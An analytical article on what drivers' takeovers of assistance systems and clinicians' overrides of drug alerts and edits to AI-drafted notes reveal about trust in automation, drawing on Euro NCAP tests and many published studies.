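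What Car? watched a 35-mile demonstration that shows why the test needs both measures. A Mazda CX-80 displayed the correct limit for 98% of the drive but scored 87% overall. If that score is the average of the two measures, as it was for the Volvo in the same demonstration, the Mazda handled only about 76% of changes correctly. A car can be right for long stretches of motorway and still make mistakes when the limit changes, which is when a driver is likely to notice. Euro NCAP cautioned that results from such a short drive don't represent the cars' real performance.

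In the official test, a car that just passes both thresholds earns the same four points as a perfect one, so carmakers gain nothing in this part of the rating from improving further. At least 60% of the test driving in each country is on motorways, so the score may be a poor guide for someone who mostly drives on country roads.

Euro NCAP also can't remove the compulsory beep, although Palao told What Car? that he doesn't think it helps. Drivers who dislike an accurate warning at 1 mph over the limit will still have a reason to switch it off.

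Euro NCAP is making some functions harder to switch off. Where its protocol requires a function to be on by default, the function must come back on for every journey, and drivers must not be able to switch it off with a single button press. If more drivers leave speed warnings on after 2026, researchers will again struggle to tell whether they do so because the warnings are more accurate or because switching them off is inconvenient. Researchers could learn more by comparing cars that have the same off switch but different accuracy scores.

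The 2026 ratings reward lane systems for smooth and intuitive operation, but according to What Car?, Euro NCAP doesn't plan to add tests of their accuracy on public roads until 2029. The demonstration Volvo carried three cameras to record its position in the lane and an accelerometer to measure the force of each steering correction. Testers want to compare those forces with how the corrections feel to the driver. Palao also plans to record when adaptive cruise control brakes for something that isn't a danger. Such tests could eventually provide comparable error rates for lane systems and adaptive cruise control.

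## What do drivers' momentary takeovers add?

An inspection at a dealership records one setting per function, however far the owner has driven. A log of takeovers can provide dozens of observations from a single trip, each with the road, the traffic and the second at which the driver stopped relying on the function. Two drivers may both use adaptive cruise control all year, but one brakes whenever a lorry pulls in ahead, while the other waits to see whether the car will slow down. Because their settings are identical, only a log of takeovers could show this difference.

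The log doesn't record why the driver took over, though. The driver may have doubted the function, or may have arrived home.

### Planned and forced takeovers

*ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 15,659 takeovers by 327 drivers in cars of 22 brands. The cars carried a windscreen device running openpilot, open-source software that can control a car or just record what its factory system does. The paper counts a takeover whenever assistance had been on for at least a second and then stayed off for at least a second. Each clip includes video and vehicle data from the ten seconds before and after the takeover. In about 63% of the clips, only the factory system was active.

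They then used a series of rules to separate planned takeovers from forced ones. If the driver went on to turn, change lanes, enter a roundabout or stop at a light, they counted the takeover as planned. They counted all other takeovers as forced. This category was meant for cases where the system switched itself off or the driver reacted to a sharp bend, faded lane markings or a vehicle too close ahead, but it would also include a driver who took over on an empty road for the pleasure of driving.

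Four experts checked 500 clips and agreed with the rules' classification of 84% of them. They judged that about 23% of the takeovers the rules classed as forced were actually planned, and that about 10% of those classed as planned were actually forced.

Drivers most often took over with the brake (39.6% of takeovers), followed by the steering wheel (25.3%) and the accelerator (13.5%). In another 7.9%, they used several controls at once. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining 13.7%, in which the driver touched neither the pedals nor the wheel, to the system, but drivers can also cancel assistance with a button, so they may have chosen to end some of these themselves. They interpret the frequent braking as a response to immediate risks, but drivers also brake for other reasons, such as red lights.

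In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) expanded the dataset to 16,446 takeovers and sorted them by what the driver was doing.

| Situation | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following a vehicle | 6,329 | 38.5% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25.5% |
| Stopping for a light or sign | 3,090 | 18.8% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 15.7% |
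| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 1.5% |

About 60% of the takeovers therefore accompanied a turn, a stop or a lane change. Most of these probably reflect where the driver wanted to go, or a known limit of the system, more than an opinion of how well it was working at that moment. The other 40% or so is only a rough upper limit on the share that reflects such an opinion, because a driver may change lanes to escape a situation that the system is handling badly.

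Few of the takeovers were emergencies. In the original dataset, 285 (1.8%) happened when the driver was less than three seconds from a collision at current speeds or less than 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Among drivers who were closing on another vehicle, the median time to collision was 14.9 seconds. Most drivers seem to have taken over because of what they expected the function to do, rather than because they had just seen it fail.

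All these shares depend heavily on a few people. Ten drivers supplied 40.4% of the original clips, while the median driver supplied 15 clips. Many drivers were also enthusiasts who had volunteered their recordings, and they may be unusually familiar with what their systems can't do.

### Closing faster than a human driver would

Wang and Zhou also tested whether takeovers depend on how the function is driving. They measured looming, the speed at which a car is closing on the vehicle ahead divided by the distance between them. A car 50 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a looming of 0.10 per second.

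The researchers first modelled how drivers brake, using 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle after taking over. They then applied the model to the period before takeovers, to estimate what a human driver would have done in the preceding second. If looming was 0.10 with the function on, and a human would have slowed enough to bring it down to 0.09, the function's excess looming is 0.01. They compared approaches that ended in a takeover with approaches from the same drives in which the function stayed on.

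Each additional 0.01 of excess looming raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. Since the analysis controlled for speed and looming itself, drivers appear to respond to how the function handles an approach as well as to how urgent the approach is. But including excess looming improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

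Closing on a vehicle faster than a human would is also not necessarily a failure. The function might have braked in time, and we can't tell from the recordings what would have happened if the driver had waited. A separate set of 749 safety-critical takeovers that the researchers reviewed provides better evidence of real errors. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 97 of those, the car's data about that vehicle didn't seem to match the video. For example, the vehicle might be plainly visible in the video but missing from the data.

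### Drivers who explained each intervention

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers to record a voice note after each intervention explaining why they had stepped in. The 17 drivers, recruited within Porsche, commuted for a week in one of the company's cars. They used an advanced cruise control that follows speed limits and slows for bends but leaves the steering to the driver. They intervened 3,335 times, about once every 1.7 minutes.

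With each driver weighted equally, personal preference accounted for 53.7% of interventions. Another 27.7% were in traffic situations that the function can't handle, such as red lights and giving way. Only 12.3% corrected wrong information from the map or sensors, such as a misread speed limit or an undetected vehicle.

When drivers intervened out of preference, they most often adjusted the speed on a straight road, which made up about a quarter of all interventions. In 85% of these cases, the driver wanted to go faster than the legal limit. The function was working as intended, so these interventions are weak evidence about trust. Most weren't takeovers, because the driver changed the set speed with a lever and left the function on. ADAS-TO would not include them, so we can't infer from the 53.7% what share of ADAS-TO's takeovers come from preference.

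Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied. The correlation between satisfaction and interventions per minute was −0.60. It was −0.53 for interventions in situations the function was designed to handle, and −0.32 and not statistically significant for those outside its design. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers are more lenient about limits they know the function has. That is plausible, but with 17 drivers the difference between the last two correlations could easily be due to chance. Satisfaction is also different from trust, and drivers who already disliked the function may have intervened more.

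Thirteen of the 17 drivers said they were satisfied with the function outside the situations where they intervened. This suggests they objected to particular behaviours, not to the function as a whole. But the drivers worked for the function's maker, already knew it well and had instructions to use it as much as possible, so the study did not include people who had given up on it.

### Taking over because of responsibility

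The 35 American drivers whom Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed often described distrusting the system only in certain places. Many took over in school zones and near roadworks, and one New Yorker used the system only on highways because cyclists could appear suddenly elsewhere. Some of this distrust came from experience. One driver's car had started to drive into a construction area marked by a cone. Other drivers were predicting failures. One doubted that current technology could detect how fast children run into the street.

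Some drivers took over for reasons other than safety. One sometimes switched off self-driving because other motorists might think its driving style was the driver's own.

Responsibility is the most interesting reason, because it could lead people to take over from a system they trust. One driver said the car could see more than they could, but that they would still be at fault in a crash. Another said they would feel responsible even if they weren't legally responsible, and that it would weigh heavily on their conscience if the car hit a child. However, the first driver's car had entered the construction area, and the second driver didn't know how far the car could see on hilly roads. All four drivers whom Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios quote on responsibility expressed some doubt about the system elsewhere in their interviews. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence that responsibility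 and doubt act together than that people disengage a system they fully trust.

A version of the decision model shows how responsibility could matter even if trust stays the same. Suppose a driver thinks the function has a chance q of mishandling the next stretch of road and causing harm H, and that taking over and switching the function back on takes effort r. Taking over is worthwhile if qH is greater than r. Let q be 0.1% everywhere and r be 1. On a motorway where H is 100, qH is 0.1, and the driver should leave the function on. Outside a school, where H might be 10,000 if the driver includes the guilt they would feel, qH is 10 and the driver should take over.

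This driver trusts the function equally in both places. But someone who always takes over near schools never sees how the function performs there, so a mistaken estimate of q could last for years.

### The cost of switching back on

The value of r depends partly on the car's design. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,260 American owners of cars that can both steer within a lane and control their speed. At the time, Ford and Nissan systems kept helping if the driver steered within the lane, while Tesla and General Motors systems stopped. Tesla drivers then had to switch the steering back on themselves, and General Motors drivers had to return to the centre of the lane before automated steering could resume.

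The owners watched videos filmed from a car like their own. In the most alarming one, the car came up behind a pickup and trailer that were weaving in and out of the next lane. 44% of Ford owners and 41% of Nissan owners said they would steer to one side of their lane if they let the system overtake, compared with 33% of both Tesla and General Motors owners. After allowing for how people said they would drive without assistance, owners of the systems that kept helping were 29% more likely to say they would steer. They were also 48% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. On an empty road, the two groups hardly differed in where they would keep their hands.

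In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that people may be less willing to intervene if they have to keep reactivating the system, which she calls "a pain". But most owners in all four groups thought their system stayed on when they steered, which complicates this explanation. Tesla owners who believed this could hardly have been considering the trouble of reactivating it, although they might have formed a habit without noticing why. The survey also recorded intentions rather than actual driving, and people who like to share the steering may choose cars that allow it.

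If the explanation is right, a high r can hide distrust. In the school example, raising r from 1 to 20 would make the driver leave the function on, even though their estimate of its reliability would be the same.

The design also determines which interventions count as takeovers. A driver who moves over slightly to give a lorry more room ends lane centring in a Tesla but not in a Ford. In all four makes, pressing the brake switches the system off, while pressing the accelerator only overrides it until the driver releases the pedal. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built both approaches to steering into a simulator. In one mode, the driver took full control by turning the wheel with more than a set force. In the other, the driver and the automation steered together throughout, so the same push on the wheel would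 never register as a takeover. Differences in takeover rates between brands could therefore reflect their engineering more than their drivers' trust.

### Do takeovers follow the risk of failure?

Drivers seem to rely on a function more in some situations than in others. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios's interviewees said they did, and MdynamiX's respondents were less satisfied with lane keeping if they drove mostly on country roads. ADAS-TO may show this too. Drivers braked more gently in the 24 critical takeovers that involved conditions such as rain, glare or darkness than in the other critical takeovers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the drivers had reclaimed control earlier, though 24 cases is a very small group.

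To judge whether drivers adjust by the right amount, researchers would need to know how often the function fails on each type of road. The invented figures below are for two drivers who cover 1,000 km on each type with the same function. The figures exclude takeovers for planned turns, stops and lane changes.

| Road | Failures without a takeover | Driver A's takeovers | Driver B's takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
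| Motorway | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| Country road | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Town | 40 | 80 | 30 |

The totals are similar, at 104 and 90, but driver A's takeovers rise in step with the failures, while driver B's don't change. Driver A looks cautious but well adjusted, whereas driver B takes over far too often on motorways and must miss at least 10 of the 40 failures in town. Researchers would still have to match individual takeovers to failures, because all 80 of driver A's takeovers in town could have happened while the function was working properly.

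A low takeover rate could mean that the function works or that the driver has stopped watching it. For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers and found that over-reliance was common. They also cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues in which drivers reported stronger intentions to intervene when automated driving became aggressive, but rarely intervened.

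Drivers also choose where to use a function. The New Yorker who uses it only on highways will never take over from it in town, and drivers who do use it in town probably trust it more than average. Researchers would therefore need continuous records of each driver's trips, including the distance driven with the function off. What happens after a takeover also matters, because a driver who switches the function back on within a minute has probably not lost much trust in it. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, similarly argues that people's later choices are stronger evidence of reliance than favourable ratings.

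The failure rates can't be measured with ordinary drivers because they often take over before anyone can see whether the function would have failed. Trained testers would have to let the function run on the same roads until they had to step in for safety. Euro NCAP's planned tests of lane systems on public roads could provide some of these figures if the results were published separately for motorways, country roads and towns.

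## What do clinicians' overrides of alerts show?

Researchers who study drug alerts, unlike those who study takeovers, can read the patient's chart afterwards and judge whether an alert deserved attention. Clinicians also see several types of alert from the same software, so researchers can check whether clinicians override the least useful types most often.

### From prescription to log entry

Many clinicians order drugs on a computer that checks each order against the patient's record. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes one such system, used at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. It compares each new drug with the patient's current ones, using about 5,000 rules about harmful combinations. If a rule describes a life-threatening interaction, the doctor can't order the new drug without stopping the other one. If the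 interaction is likely to cause serious injury, a window interrupts the order and recommends, for example, avoiding the combination. The doctor must then either cancel the order or override the alert and choose a reason, such as "Will monitor as recommended". Warnings about less serious interactions don't interrupt the order.

The log records the two drugs, the date, the prescriber, the choice and the reason, but not whether the doctor read the alert. A cancelled order doesn't prove that the doctor agreed with the alert, because the doctor can enter the order again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many physicians did this, and counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

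### Do clinicians override the least useful alerts?

Nanji and colleagues (2018) studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed hospital. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts. They overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate.

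An earlier study led by Nanji covered eight types of outpatient alert. The table takes both studies' figures from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020). The last column estimates how many of every 100 alerts clinicians wrongly overrode, calculated by multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

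| Patients | What the alert concerns | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Wrongly overridden, per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Allergy | 81.9% | 96.5% | 3 |
| Hospital | Interaction between two drugs | 68.2% | 62.0% | 26 |
| Hospital | Duplicate drug | 51.9% | 98.0% | 1 |
| Outpatient | Substitute from the approved drug list | 85.0% | 57.0% | 37 |
| Outpatient | Patient's age | 79.0% | 39.0% | 48 |
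| Outpatient | Kidney function | 78.0% | 12.0% | 69 |
| Outpatient | Allergy | 77.4% | 92.0% | 6 |
| Outpatient | Interaction between two drug classes | 69.7% | 69.0% | 22 |
| Outpatient | Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12.0% | 53 |
| Outpatient | Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82.0% | 5 |
| Outpatient | Interaction between a drug and a class | 24.4% | 88.0% | 3 |

If clinicians overrode the least useful types of alert most, the override rate and the share of overrides that reviewers approved should rise together. Across the eight outpatient types, the correlation is about −0.43, but with so few types, that is compatible with no relationship. In the clearest mismatch, outpatient clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although reviewers approved 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones.

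The hospital study found the same problem with kidney alerts, where reviewers approved only 2.2% of overrides, and with age alerts, where they approved 26.4%. These low figures explain how the overall approval rate could be about 60% when every hospital alert type in the table has a higher rate. Poly and colleagues also list an override rate of 46.2% for all six types in that study. If that rate is right, clinicians overrode the types missing from the table less often than the three in it. For kidney and age alerts, this would reflect well on the clinicians, because reviewers approved so few of those overrides.

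Clinicians may also be better at choosing which alerts to override within a type than between types. They accepted 71% of outpatient duplicate-drug alerts, and reviewers approved most of the overrides. We would expect this if clinicians were picking out the useless alerts to override. But the reviewers didn't assess the alerts that clinicians accepted, so those may have been equally useless.

### How reviewers judge an override

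Reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, compare each override with written criteria and the patient's chart. Slight and colleagues first ruled out combinations with specified dangers, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. For the remaining overrides, they checked the doctor's stated reason against the chart. A doctor who promised to monitor a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, had to order a clotting test within three weeks. If the doctor wrote that the patient already tolerated the combination, the patient had to have taken the newer drug for at least five half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug).

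Reviewers within a study usually agree closely. Poly and colleagues found kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores show only that reviewers apply the same criteria in the same way.

Researchers can judge overrides of what appear to be the same alerts very differently. Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of interaction alert overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's outpatient study. Both studies covered 2009 to 2011 and found that clinicians overrode 60.2% of interaction alerts, and Nanji worked on both. Slight and colleagues sampled from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, which should have lowered the share judged appropriate. Counting only the overrides in which the doctor also took the expected action would reduce their figure to 43%, still far above 12%.

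Some criteria for judging overrides are also stricter than the decision model. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), a study of intensive care, reviewers counted an override of a drug interaction alert as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk, however rare the harm. Under the decision model, a doctor should override such an alert if the drug's benefit outweighs that small risk. Some overrides that the reviewers counted as inappropriate may therefore have been sound decisions.

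### Why the override rate can't show calibration

Suppose ten of every 100 alerts deserve attention. A careful doctor would override the other 90. A doctor who overrides 90 at random, without reading any, has the same 90% override rate but on average heeds only one of the ten useful alerts.

Reviewing only the overrides is not enough to tell the two doctors apart clearly. Because 90% of the alerts are useless, even the careless doctor's overrides are right 90% of the time. Reviewers would also need to check the alerts each doctor accepted.

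Clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode every kidney alert in a study reported by EHRIntelligence. Reviewers judged 12.5% of the alerts recommending a dose change to be appropriate, and approved 90.5% of the overrides. For alerts recommending that a drug be avoided, they judged 29.6% appropriate and approved 76.5% of the overrides. Clinicians who override everything aren't distinguishing good alerts from bad, but most of these decisions were right because most of the alerts were poor. The clinicians also overrode some good alerts. The researchers found five cases of harm from a drug, four of them after inappropriate overrides.

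The override rate is a poor guide to whether clinicians were right to override an alert. They overrode 100% of kidney alerts at this hospital and 78% at Nanji's outpatient clinics, but reviewers approved far more of the hospital's overrides.

### Overrides of the most dangerous combinations

Edrees and colleagues (2020) focused on high-priority interaction alerts at an academic health centre with a new record system. Clinicians overrode 95.7% of the alerts (15,318 of 16,011). The most severe alerts covered combinations that the centre had previously classed as "hard stops", which a doctor can't bypass. Clinicians overrode 87.3% of these, compared with 95.8% of the other high-priority alerts.

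Clinicians therefore treated the most severe alerts differently, but the reviewers still approved only one of the 193 overrides of those alerts, compared with 68.7% of a sample of the other overrides.

The study's overall figure of 45.4% understates how often clinicians' overrides are appropriate in everyday practice. Overrides of the most severe alerts made up a third of those reviewed, but only about 1.3% of all overrides. If each group were weighted by its actual share, the overall figure would be about 68%.

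The researchers also looked for harm in 423 cases where the patient received the drug after an override. They found 29 adverse drug events (injuries from a drug). The rate was 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones, so the reviewers' judgements did identify riskier decisions. More than 90% of the inappropriate overrides still led to no harm that the researchers could find, so a doctor who judged these alerts only by patient outcomes would usually see nothing go wrong after ignoring one.

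### Alerts from machine-learned models

Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, but MedGuard, a system from the Taiwanese company AESOP Technology, learned from 1.3 billion prescriptions which drugs usually go with which diagnoses. It warns the doctor when nothing in the patient's record seems to justify a drug.

Poly, Islam and Li, in *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, examined 1,409 MedGuard alerts from one month at a Taipei hospital. Doctors overrode 38.7% of them. The researchers reviewed 500 of the overrides and judged 2.2% appropriate. At first sight, doctors accepted most of the alerts and were nearly always wrong when they didn't.

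However, doctors often accepted an alert without changing the drug. The figures for each department add up to 643 accepted alerts, and doctors changed the drug after only 72 of them, which is about 5% of all alerts. By that measure, MedGuard looks much like older systems whose alerts doctors override more than 90% of the time. The two pharmacists who judged the overrides were also affiliated with AESOP.

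Doctors may have accepted some alerts by adding a missing diagnosis. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, explain that earlier studies found most of the drugs MedGuard flagged were flagged because a diagnosis was missing. A doctor who overrides such an alert may be treating the patient correctly but failing to record the diagnosis.

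Liu and colleagues tested a version that suggests the missing diagnosis. At another Taiwanese hospital, 44 physicians accepted a suggestion in 56.55% of the 10,006 prescriptions it flagged. Acceptance ranged from 0% in rheumatology and 10.94% in haematology and oncology to 96.59% in ophthalmology. It also varied by drug: doctors accepted 27.7% of suggestions for nervous-system drugs and 79% for drugs in the genitourinary and sex-hormone group. Doctors may have learned where the software was accurate, but the study didn't measure accuracy by specialty or drug group.

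Acceptance also fell from 72% to 51% during the year. The number of doctors using the software rose from 17 to 44 and new departments joined, so the later figures partly come from different people. Doctors might also have tired of the alerts or found more mistakes in them.

Better targeting may make alerts more persuasive. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes MedAware, a machine-learned system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It gave almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older system. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is almost certainly per alert, because if it counted total changes, each MedAware alert would have to be about 800 times as likely to change a prescription as an alert from the older system. The improvement could have come from the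 alerts being more accurate, less frequent or both.

Machine learning doesn't guarantee accurate alerts. The Epic Sepsis Model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent test cited in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, only 12% of its alerts were right and it caught only 33% of cases. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The 12% and 13% figures come from different evaluations, and the alerts staff acknowledged may not have been the ones that were right.

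Muting this model after a false alert can also hide a later, correct one, because patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated this muting on a newer version of the model and found that its score for telling patients apart fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

### Distrust or fatigue?

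Researchers often blame overrides on alert fatigue, a term that covers several processes. A clinician may have too much information to sort through, or may respond less to an alert after seeing it many times. Unlike distrust, neither requires the clinician to believe the alert is wrong. Distrust can also exist without fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, some clinicians said poor alerts didn't tire them because they had stopped relying on the alerts.

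Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested the two explanations for fatigue with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. If overload causes fatigue, busier clinicians should accept fewer alerts. If clinicians stop responding because alerts are repeated, they should accept a new alert less often over time.

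Neither the number of patients nor the number of visits per year made a clear difference to how often clinicians overrode alerts. But annual totals are a crude measure of workload, because a part-time clinician can have few visits in a year and still be rushed in every one. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether clinicians override more alerts at the end of a long shift.

The number of reminders per visit mattered much more. Each extra reminder lowered a clinician's likelihood of accepting any one of them by 30%. Fatigue may explain this, but limited time could also produce much of the effect. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and has time to act on 0.6 of them on average, an acceptance rate of 20%. If a fourth reminder appears and the clinician still acts on 0.6, the rate falls by a quarter, to 15%, even if the clinician trusts the reminders as much as before.

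Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. A doctor who has already considered a reminder and rejected it for good reasons can consistently reject it again without being fatigued.

In one study, responses to six new reminders did not decline over time. In an earlier study it cites, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians may keep responding longer to reminders that help their own patients than to requests that mainly help researchers.

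These results come mostly from reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further. The clearest difference was between professions: nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%. Both groups used the same software, so the gap may reflect training, confidence in their own judgement or the patients they saw.

Evidence on kidney alerts also links higher volume to more overrides. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers who received more than 20 of these alerts over three years overrode 90.5%, compared with an average of 70% among the rest. Twenty alerts in three years is not many, although these prescribers also saw other types. Some may instead have overridden the alerts because they specialised in patients with poor kidney function and knew how to manage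 the risk.

Clinicians clearly override alerts more often when the alerts repeat or when there are more of them, but these studies can't show how much of the increase is due to fatigue. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of alerts while keeping their accuracy the same, and ask clinicians how often they thought the alerts were right.

### The reasons clinicians record

The reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert should show whether they distrusted it. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019), Wright, McEvoy and colleagues collected these reasons from ten American sites, where clinicians overrode 91% of 3.1 million interaction alerts in 2016. Together, the sites offered 177 different reasons, with the number per site ranging from three to 100.

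Half of the 177 override reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many sites used one list of reasons for every type of alert, so clinicians could explain overriding an interaction alert by choosing "Patient is NOT pregnant", for example. They chose irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times, which shows that some clinicians were just trying to close the window.

Clinicians most often said that they would monitor the patient or take precautions. This accounted for about 40% of recorded reasons, compared with 20% for the alert not being clinically significant and 18% for the benefit outweighing the risk. A clinician who promises to monitor the patient seems to accept that the danger is real. If these answers were honest, most overrides would reflect a different plan for handling a risk, not distrust of the alert.

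These answers may be unreliable, however. One site supplied two-thirds of all the recorded reasons, so the totals mostly reflect its list of 16 options. Only half the sites offered the most common type of reason. Clinicians also don't always do what they promise. Slight and colleagues checked 121 overrides in which the doctor had promised to monitor the patient and the drug combination had passed an initial screening. The doctor had monitored the patient in only 35.5% of them.

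Letting clinicians type their own reasons doesn't reliably show why they override alerts. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and that 68% of the entries they typed were meaningless characters.

In the intensive care study, the override reason closest to an expression of distrust was "Inaccurate warning". Clinicians chose it for 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers examined 93 of these and agreed with the clinicians on 40 of 48 allergy alerts and 21 of 30 dose alerts, but on none of the 15 interaction alerts. This suggests that clinicians are better at recognising a bad allergy alert than a bad interaction alert. However, most of the disputed interaction alerts concerned heart rhythm, and intensive care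 staff may have thought their close monitoring made those warnings irrelevant. Only 22 of 493 clinicians ever used this reason, so its rarity doesn't show that the others trusted the alerts.

### Which parts of an AI draft do clinicians keep?

Newer software drafts text for clinicians instead of interrupting them. At the University of California, Irvine, it listens to a patient's visit and drafts the history, physical exam, results, and assessment and plan sections of the note. Clinicians can insert each section separately, which is closer to switching individual functions on and off than overriding an alert is. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 of these clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, and some said they used only the sections they considered more reliable.

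Edits give a more detailed record. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes from the same health system. They found 713 edited passages and sorted the changes by content, placing some passages in more than one category.

| What the edit changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
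| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Medical or everyday wording | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

The table shows how edits were distributed across types of content, not how often each type needed one, so it doesn't establish that clinicians trust the software least with tests and orders. If drafts mention orders twice as often as medication, clinicians will edit orders twice as often even when the software handles both equally well.

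Many edits also have little to do with accuracy. In the interviews, 17 clinicians described correcting factual errors, while 25 described edits for billing, legal or evidential reasons and 26 wanted a more professional or concise note. One explained that doctors write "low suspicion for lupus" rather than ruling it out, in case they turn out to be wrong. A doctor could make that change while agreeing with the draft's medical judgement.

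Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that clinicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), so specialty may explain part of the range. An untouched note could mean that the draft was excellent or that the clinician didn't read it carefully.

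Clinicians may object more to what an AI-drafted note leaves out than to what it contains. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted none. But only nine of the 40 consultants with access used the tool, along with 11 of 23 trainees, so these edits come from the people most willing to try it.

Clinicians seem to keep much less of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch study of 919 messages, they started from the draft 58% of the time, but only about a quarter of the replies they sent (227) kept more than 10% of its text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in real clinics used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

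However, counting the words that survive can underestimate agreement. In an example from the Dutch study, the draft explained that norovirus can remain in the stool for three weeks and advised the patient to wait that long before sending a sample. The clinician's reply also mentioned three weeks, in different words, but added some sympathy and advised waiting four weeks. The clinician had rewritten nearly all of the draft but disagreed with it only about how long to wait.

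## Can alerts that are nearly always overridden be turned off safely?

A clinician who dismisses the same alert every day usually can't switch it off. A hospital committee decides which alerts to keep, and it may have to decide for everyone. Its members can see that staff override an alert, but not why. The alert may be useless, badly timed or broken, or it may warn of a rare danger and be wrong nearly every time but occasionally vital.

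### How overrides reach the committee

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The team used the record system's reporting tool to count how many times in early 2023 staff dismissed an interruptive alert without acting on it. Of the about 1,500 alerts that could interrupt staff, eleven accounted for nearly half of the overrides. Van der Sijs, Mulder and van Gelder found a similar pattern at a Rotterdam hospital, where 20 drug interaction alerts accounted for 76% of overrides of that type. A committee can therefore deal with much of the problem by reviewing a short list of alerts.

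At Mayo, a panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff discussed why the hospital needed each of eleven alerts and why people overrode it. Eight of the alerts had steady override rates between 86% and 99%. The panel attributed four of these eight to regulatory requirements, so the hospital had a reason to keep them however often staff dismissed them.

The most common alert reminded doctors to verify which medicines a patient took at home. Staff dismissed 99% of about 303,000 reminders. The panel explained that the alert appears when doctors open the home medicines section of the record before the pharmacists have finished with it. A doctor who dismisses the alert may still agree that someone should check the medicines.

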